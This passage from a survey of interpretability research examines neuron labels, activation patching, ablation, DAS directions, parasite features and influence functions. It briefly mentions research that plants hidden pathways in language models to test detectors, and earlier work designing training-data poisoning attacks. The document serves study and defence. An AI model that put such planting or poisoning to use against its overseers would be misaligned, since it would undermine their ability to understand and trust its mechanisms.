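Huang, Geiger and colleagues then examined the explanations with the highest scores. Their first test required a neuron to activate on all text that fits its explanation and on nothing else. A neuron explained as "Canadian cities", for example, should activate on Toronto and Montreal but not on Chicago. In the second test, they replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt and checked whether the model's output changed as the explanation implied. Even the best explanations had high error rates in the first test, and the neurons had little or no effect in the second.

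The first result is direct evidence against the labels. The second is harder to interpret, because a model may represent a concept with many neurons at once, so changing one may do almost nothing even if its label is right. In either case, a high score on GPT-4's prediction task did not establish what the neuron contributed to the model's behaviour.

### Small circuits made of neurons

By this time, many researchers had concluded that neurons were the wrong unit to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that part of the case against neurons came from an unfair comparison.

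In each layer of a transformer, a component called the MLP turns a token's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and mixes the results into a vector of the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons. The layer adds the MLP's output to the *residual stream*, a running sum of what all the layers so far have produced. Earlier comparisons with SAEs used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of the neurons, although nothing in the architecture gives a single output coordinate a role of its own.

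Arora and colleagues tested the difference on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one. They ranked neurons by how much each seemed to contribute to m on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top-ranked ones as the circuit C, and set all other neurons to their average activations. On 40 new pairs they then computed

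faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.8 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. They also did the reverse, averaging only the neurons in the circuit. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the model's preference for the right verb should then disappear.

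Circuits of true neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the MLP's output. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents when the researchers ranked components with Integrated Gradients, but a newer ranking method, RelP, eliminated this difference. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. These counts can overstate the number of distinct neurons, because the same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts twice.

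This is good evidence that a small group of neurons matters for agreement, even though Morcos and colleagues found that individual neurons with clear labels often matter little. It doesn't show that each of the 200 has a simple meaning, and choosing between two forms of a verb is a narrow task. Arora and colleagues returned to a broader one, the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by changing those neurons. These neurons belong to the model itself, whereas the Anthropic researchers who first studied the question used features of a substitute network.

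### The case that networks are "already clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata made a more sweeping challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, had helped to establish the old view, had studied many of the examples behind that evidence at OpenAI, and had started the project in which GPT-4 labelled neurons.

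The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If superposition explains this, the two share a neuron only because they rarely interfere, and no common feature links them. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape found in both. The two accounts make different predictions about V shapes on objects that are neither cats nor cars.

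Another well-known example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A neuron for cars appeared to feed into a set of neurons for dogs, and they took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the required form. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clean examples of superposition, as well as neurons that respond to only one thing. It found these by training probes that could each use only a few neurons. A probe can read a combination of neurons that the network itself never uses, so the superposition examples may not meet Cammarata's standard.

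Cammarata's alternative explanation is *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron adds related cases to the ones it already detects, then cases related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could conclude that it detected two unrelated things. The danger of this explanation is that a determined reader can find some chain of associations between almost any two things. The strongest evidence for it is therefore a record of the neuron during training, which should show the intermediate steps in the right order.

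Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in the original network were easy to interpret, but Cammarata judged 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret in the retrained one. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks used coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

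These experiments are a serious problem for the view that InceptionV1 was illegible because it had too few neurons, since a network of the same size could be legible. They are weaker evidence about the original network, which had a different architecture. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and found that its least legible neurons were expanding into neighbouring concepts. But in all these experiments, a person decides whether a neuron is easy to interpret, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown how convincing a misleading theme can be.

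### What the 90 per cent figure counts

Modern language models often have neurons whose activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative, with a different effect for each sign. Cammarata calls these two sides *poles* and counts them separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent had two related functions, and about 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

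Earlier figures were much lower. When Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. But the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent doesn't measure progress on a single test. GPT-4's labels had to account for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activations, whereas Cammarata's audit checks whether those activations seem to belong to one job.

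How many neurons respond to only one thing depends heavily on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron in the audit that responds strongly to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and one for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Under a strict definition of "one thing", these neurons respond to several things, but a looser definition would include the weaker, related responses. When Cammarata considered only strong activations, in small samples, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. The count also changes if one treats similar idioms in two languages as separate.

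The tool used to identify a neuron's function can also affect the result. Cammarata's automated tool looked only at the text before a token, so it reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, which was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata considers the overall percentage a rough indication and included it partly because early readers of the essay wanted a number.

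### The replies

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, according to *Media Monitor*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reported that Nanda also thinks Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field, *Media Monitor* also reported.

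The essay describes itself as a working hypothesis and its audit as preliminary, which gives Potts some support. Potts was one of Huang's co-authors on the 2023 tests, in which convincing labels failed when researchers tested them with near misses and interventions. Assigning a job to a neuron is only the first step in such a test. Even if every neuron had exactly one job, researchers would still have to work out how huge numbers of neurons combine to produce an answer.

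Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible because Cammarata's figure is the share of poles with one apparent main job, while Hilton's is about how much of a model's computation anyone can explain. Cammarata accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

### New measurements

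In November 2026 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert activations to zero for each token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped these uses into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

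AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Using a description, a language model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy comparison because random text is rarely close to a neuron's topic. The near misses used by Huang and colleagues would be harder. A tougher test was to ablate a neuron and replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that replacing strong activations could repair. That is much better evidence than a good theme, because the model itself had to run on the predicted values.

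The sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked it on 23 models. The study allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. Within every family of ordinary, or *dense*, models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
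|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The 7.8 per cent share kept in Goodfire's own test excluded the *shared expert*, an MLP that processes every token. Including it raises the share to about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons, although 12 per cent would have been enough if the researchers had ranked all the neurons together.

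These numbers are consistent with the small circuits that Arora and colleagues found. A couple of hundred neurons can determine whether a model chooses "have" or "has", but preserving its predictions across all possible next tokens takes far more. The numbers also support the worry that labelling neurons leaves most of the explaining still to be done, since a list of the neurons needed for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have 286,000 entries.

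Researchers can also interpret a neuron by its effect on the output. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so they can check which words that vector makes more likely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", which is also the first word of the software's name, John the Ripper. An automated label based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John.

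Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron might still contribute different concepts in different contexts, so this doesn't show that 99 per cent of neurons contribute only one concept. But it does suggest that some of the apparent confusion came from labelling neurons only by what activates them.

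Even if most neurons are readable, superposition may still occur elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater, but not among the neurons. She reasons that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, researchers can often study neurons directly but will still need other methods to study the residual stream.

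For practical work, it may be enough that some neurons are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text without training anything or using labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods.

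## Interventions that misled: activation patching and ablation

Probes and neuron labels describe what activations correlate with. To test whether a model uses those activations, researchers change them and observe the output, and for a while this seemed to answer the question that probes couldn't. But tests since 2022 have shown that removing an important component may barely change the output, and that an intervention can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

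### How patching and ablation work

Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out which components supply the city, a researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on the Colosseum prompt twice, once unchanged and once with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the replacement changes the answer to "Paris", that component's activation was enough to change the city.

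Usually a single component moves the answer only part of the way, so researchers measure the shift. A *logit* is the model's raw score for a token. If D is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", the effect of the patch is

(D_patched − D_Colosseum) / (D_Eiffel − D_Colosseum)

With values of 4 for the Eiffel Tower run, −4 for the Colosseum run and 2 for the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

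Ablation removes a component's contribution, and researchers do it in three main ways. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0. This can hurt the model's performance even when the information the component carries about the input is irrelevant to the task, because later layers may depend on the component's usual average. *Mean ablation* replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of inputs, which removes whatever varies within that set and keeps the rest. *Resample ablation* replaces the activation with one from another input, so it is a form of activation patching used to remove information.

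Activation patching and ablation seemed stronger than probing because the output can change only if something later in the network responds to the altered activation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still credits patching with "definitive causal claims", whereas probing finds correlations. An intervention establishes that a particular change had a particular effect, but it doesn't by itself show that the model normally reaches its answer that way.

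### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model assigns a higher probability to the correct name (here "Mary") than to the repeated one ("John") in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

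GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 *attention heads* each. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with *path patching*, which changes what one component sends along chosen connections and leaves its other connections alone. They found 26 heads in seven groups. In outline:

- Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
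- Four *S-Inhibition* heads pass this on and steer later heads away from "John".
- Three *Name Mover* heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two *Negative Name Mover* heads push against the correct answer, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.

Wang and colleagues also had evidence that didn't come from patching. When they calculated a Name Mover's output if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They also used the circuit to predict that an extra sentence repeating "Mary" would lead the model to the wrong name, because the model relies on detecting repetition. With that sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead.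 They concede that somebody could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

Replacing every head outside the circuit with its average reduced the logit difference by only 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. This result is less impressive than it looks, because a cruder circuit that left out two of the seven groups, including the negative heads, came within 0.1 of the whole model's logit difference. A circuit can match the model's average performance while leaving out heads with opposing effects.

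Wang and colleagues therefore also tested *completeness*. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether performance fell equally in both. The differences were small when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets where the difference reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit was missing parts of the model that help with the task. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders reported a further weakness of faithfulness scores, which can vary greatly with seemingly minor changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

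### Models that compensate for damage

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had started copying the name. The team called the eight of these with the most direct influence *Backup Name Movers*. Someone relying on this ablation alone would conclude that the Name Movers hardly matter, although path patching had shown that they contribute strongly to the intact model's answer.

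Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout. After they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss. They also found that late MLP layers push down the model's leading prediction. If an ablation weakens that prediction, these layers may push it down less, which would hide more of the damage. Rushing and Nanda examined such *self-repair* further in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024).

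A small effect from ablating a component is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Path patching partly avoids this problem because it can measure a head's direct contribution to the output while holding later heads' outputs fixed.

### Results that depend on the set-up

Patching needs a second run in which the model no longer gives the original answer. Researchers can produce one by replacing the key word with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, or by adding strong random noise to the word's embedding. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used noise to support an influential claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject.

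Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment with both noise and swapped words. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with swapped words. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring layers together. Restoring windows of three, five and ten layers made the peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may really work together, but then the result describes the whole window rather than the layer at its centre.

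In the indirect-object circuit, noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. On ordinary prompts, the Name Movers place an average of 58 per cent of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, they show the same pattern with the names reversed. After noise, their attention is split, with 26 per cent on one name and 21 per cent on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads brought the logit difference fully back after a swap but only about halfway back after noise.

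The results also depend on the measure and on which words are corrupted. After a swap, GPT-2 small gave the original name a probability of 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, a head that works against that name could lower it by at most 0.03, barely enough to count as a detection. For this reason, measuring probability failed to reveal one of the two Negative Name Movers, while measuring the logit difference revealed both. Corrupting the second "John" failed to reveal most of the Name Movers, but corrupting the two names at the start of the sentence revealed all three with almost every method.

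Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words in the prompt, measuring logit differences, and patching single layers first. Every head they detected was already in the circuit, so their findings cast less doubt on the circuit than on any single sweep of patches. The set-ups differed mostly in which heads they missed.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change it. Meng and colleagues changed facts with a small edit to the output weights W of one MLP layer:

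W′ = W + abᵀ

Let k be the layer's activation for "Eiffel Tower" and v an output that would make the model answer "Rome". The researcher chooses b so that bᵀk = 1 and changes to other outputs stay small, then sets a = v − Wk. The layer's output for "Eiffel Tower" is then W′k = Wk + a = v.

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits can work even in layers where, according to patching, the model doesn't store the fact. The formula makes this less surprising, since k only has to identify the subject and W doesn't have to contain the old fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact was stored, and knowing where a fact is stored doesn't help much in choosing which layer to edit. Other studies from 2023 found that editing one fact often fails to change the facts that follow from it.

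### A patch that works through an idle pathway

Concepts rarely occupy a whole component, so researchers began to patch single directions. If v has length 1, and h_A and h_B are a component's activations on two inputs, patching from A into B along v gives

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Everything at right angles to v stays as it was. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a tiny network how this can go wrong. The network takes a number x and computes three hidden activations, (x, 0, x). Its output is

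y = 2h₂ + h₃

so the output always equals x. The output doesn't read h₁ at all. It does read h₂, but h₂ is zero on every input. The signal travels through h₃.

Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations are h_A = (5, 0, 5) and h_B = (1, 0, 1), and their projections on v are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0), to h_B and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

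| Direction patched | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ together, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch is as good as the one along h₃ when judged by the output. It works because h₁ differs between the two inputs and the patch turns that difference into activity in h₂, which is otherwise inactive.

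Real MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers but seemed to play little part in the indirect-object circuit. They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent, to look for a direction in this MLP that carries the position of the repeated name. They compared it with a direction in the residual stream after the same layer.

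| What they patched | Fall in logit difference (per cent) | Predictions reversed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: all activations | −8 | 0.0 |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP: same, without the unread part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream: all activations | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: same, without the unread part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

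A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the model favours the wrong name on average. Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when the part that the Name Movers don't read was removed. Makelov and colleagues also confirmed that the S-Inhibition heads write to this direction.

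They also gave an MLP random weights, trained a DAS direction on its activations and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction from the real MLP did. The effect depended on the layer's place in the network rather than on anything the layer had learned.

The same construction explains the puzzle about editing, because an edit can succeed by activating a pathway that is normally idle. Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL along which patching switched the model's answer from one fact to another, even though patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. They proved that for every such patch there is an edit of the form W + abᵀ with the same effect on the layer's output at the patched token. In experiments, these edits changed the model's answers about as well as the patches did.

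### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped invent DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accepted that such directions are common but rejected the word "illusion". In their view, the directions reflect how a network represents information. Inputs naturally cause variation along directions that later weights ignore, and a good representation may include some of that variation.

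They used the toy network to argue against the test that removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output. Everyone agrees that h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), is the correct one. Since the output is 2h₂ + h₃, the part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along that part gives only 1.8, so the test would reject the correct direction.

Their figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. They state that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss even larger, but the rescaled patch gives exactly 5. However, the test then passes both directions, because the readable part of (1, 1, 0)/√2 also points along (0, 2, 1) and so gives 5 as well. Makelov and colleagues had themselves noted that the labels in the toy network are artificial, because rotating the hidden activations can make the "illusory" direction play the role of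 h₃. They argue that in a language model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

Wu and colleagues also found the language-model evidence weak. They see a direction that reverses 4.2 per cent of predictions as a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage while behaviour barely changes. For example, if the model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50 per cent. Makelov and colleagues reply that several heads contribute to the answer in this circuit, so a single component that removes half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely reverses the answer alone. The average logit difference here was about 3.5, much larger than in the near-tie example.

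The criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, and each direction may encode little more than "give this answer". A 2024 conference version under the same title, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues, acknowledges that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply.

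The two sides largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got about 4 per cent reversals in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. The two sides disagree about whether an explanation should describe the route a model takes on ordinary inputs or any causal structure that an intervention can reveal. Someone who only wants to control the model can use either kind of direction, but anyone who claims that layer 8's MLP carries the name's position in normal operation has to explain why replacing the whole MLP doesn't move the answer that way.

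### Matching a network to an algorithm

DAS is one method of *causal abstraction*, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. The researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations and checks whether both produce the same output. An *alignment map* translates between activations and variables.

How strict the test is depends on which maps it allows. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that with arbitrary invertible nonlinear maps, researchers can match any network to any algorithm. A perfect score then carries no information about the network, because the match can come from the map alone. Linear maps can mislead too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed in *Parasite Features* (November 2026), so allowing only linear maps would not fully solve the problem.

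They invented a rule that no competent English speaker follows: use a singular verb after a man and a plural verb after a woman. Suppose, in a simplified case, that an activation has two coordinates. The first, g, is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. Now choose the invertible linear map

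u₁ = g, u₂ = n − 2g

For "man", u = (−1, 1). Replacing u₁ with its value for "woman" gives n = u₂ + 2u₁ = 1 + 2 = 3, so the model writes "The man are". Replacing u₁ for "woman" with its value for "man" gives n = −5, and the verb stays singular. The network passes the test for the absurd rule, although gender never affects its verbs in normal use.

Sutter and colleagues use the term *parasite feature* for a feature that joins a direction separating two groups of inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They proved that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist and the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each. Both directions may have real uses elsewhere in the model, unlike in the toy network of Makelov and colleagues.

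They found such maps for the absurd rule in Pythia-1b and for a more plausible rule in Llama 3.1 8B. When Llama adds 27 and 64, it might compute a "carry the one" variable. Replacing that variable with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they found a plane of activations where this replacement usually had the predicted effect. But deleting the plane lowered accuracy on ordinary additions only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. After deleting random planes, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent. They acknowledge that self-repair could hide some of the damage.

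The addition result is more worrying because researchers had seriously proposed that variable, whereas nobody would propose the rule about men and women. The rotations that DAS normally uses were much less successful in both tasks. Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features, but only under stricter conditions.

### Activations the model never produces

The silent unit in the toy network became active because the patch created a combination, (3, 2, 1), that no input produces. In November 2025, Grant and colleagues reported that common interventions routinely push a language model's activations outside their normal distribution. They distinguished harmless departures, which don't affect later computation, from *pernicious* ones, which activate pathways that the model doesn't use on natural inputs, but they left open how to tell the two apart.

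An obvious approach is to measure how far a patched activation is from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' outputs, flags activations more than two standard deviations away. It treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs.

In September 2026, Liu and Chen tested such detectors in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by creating cases with known answers. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. For about 1.4 million interventions, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and repeated the intervention to see whether its success had depended on them.

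Distance to the nearest normal activation was a poor way to tell which successful interventions relied on a planted pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, and it did not exceed 0.62 on any task. The distance measure used in *reward-lens* was inconsistent, with values from 0.32 to 0.82, although Liu and Chen didn't test the library's additional rule about effect size.

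Their own detector limits each neuron later in the network to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It achieved an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. A more elaborate version improved most of these results but still failed in some cases.

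The experiments also show why searching for a direction is riskier than copying a whole activation. DAS optimizes the direction to produce the right answer, regardless of which pathway it uses. On the pronoun task, in models whose planted pathways showed up in individual neurons, most of the effect came from those pathways in 81 to 100 per cent of the cases where DAS succeeded.

Planted pathways are designed to be easy to trigger, so these rates don't show how common the problem is in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did so on a subject-verb task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the information. These figures are reassuring about ordinary patches, but the check can easily miss unusual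 combinations of normal-looking activations.

### Sufficiency, necessity and normal use

A successful patch shows *sufficiency*, meaning that the new activation was enough to change the answer with the rest of the run held fixed. An ablation that destroys the answer is evidence of *necessity*, though replacing activations with zeros or noise can also break a model in ways unrelated to the task. Neither experiment alone establishes *normal use*, meaning that the model relies on the activation when nobody intervenes. Both (1, 1, 0)/√2 and h₃ are sufficient to control the toy network, but only h₃ carries its signal in normal use.

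To claim that a model normally uses a particular mechanism, researchers now need several kinds of evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for patching that restores a behaviour, ablation that destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit that preserves it, and success on new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated activations as a control. For a learned direction, the work by Makelov and colleagues suggests also comparing the effect of patching it with that of patching the whole component, checking which earlier components write to it, and preferring directions in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch.

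Explanations of circuits often assume that effects measured one at a time still hold when two components change together. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculated how little single patches can reveal about this assumption in an idealized case where the components respond to one another linearly. If the output is a cubic function of two components, the function has 10 coefficients, and patching one component at a time can determine at most 7 independent combinations of them. With five components, there are 56 coefficients, and it can determine at most 16 independent combinations.

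Their direct test uses four runs. Let Y(u, v) be the logit difference when the researcher sets component A to u and component B to v, with 0 standing for a component's normal output:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed, T is zero. Kadu and colleagues measured T for pairs of S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads in the indirect-object circuit. In the median run, T's typical size was only 2.62 per cent of the Name Mover's usual effect, although the largest deviation from zero within a run was typically 17.4 per cent. When they repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts, the deviations stayed within limits they had set in advance. They couldn't tell whether the deviations were larger than for unrelated heads, because many of the control values were too close to rounding error.

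This supports adding the two heads' direct effects on the model's output. But the circuit's central claim is that S-Inhibition heads change which name the Name Mover copies, and Kadu and colleagues didn't test this because they held the Name Mover's output constant. The evidence for that claim is still the path patching from 2022.

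## Retraining as the test: the fall and revival of influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a model would differ if one example had been missing from its training data. Researchers can check an estimate by deleting the example and training the model again. When they did this with deep networks around 2020, the estimates often correlated poorly with the results. Influence functions have since returned as a tool for studying language models, partly because researchers redefined what they estimate and partly because newer versions do predict the results of retraining.

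### The effect of one missing example

Let L(z) be a network's loss on a training example z. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize J, the average loss over N examples. The estimated weights without z are

θ₋z ≈ θ + (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describe how sharply J curves as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. At the minimum, the gradients from all the examples cancel. Removing z upsets this balance, so the weights move in a direction that raises the loss on z, and they move further where J is flatter.

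To estimate the effect on a test example t, researchers combine this movement with the gradient of the loss on t:

change in L(t) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If the result is positive, removing z would make the network worse on t.

The simplest example has a single weight θ and a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each number x, so the best θ is the mean. Suppose ten numbers have a mean of 5 and one of them is 14. The gradient for 14 is 5 − 14 = −9 and the second derivative is 1, so the estimated change in θ from removing 14 is (1/10) × 1 × (−9) = −0.9. The other nine numbers add up to 36, so their mean is 4 and the exact change is −1.0. The estimate is slightly too small because H still includes the curvature from 14. With a million numbers, the difference would be negligible.

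The derivation assumes that J has one minimum, that training has reached it, and that removing one example barely changes the weights. Deep networks have many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one. In some directions J may be flat or curve downwards, so H may have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore add a *damping* constant λ to the diagonal of H. Even for the digit reader, with 13,002 weights, H has 169 million entries, so researchers approximate the product H⁻¹∇L(z) without writing out H in full.

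### Early promise and the 2020 tests

Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions from statistics to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, using them to explain predictions, find mislabelled training examples and design attacks that poison training data. They also showed that influence estimates worked for a small image network with 2,600 parameters.

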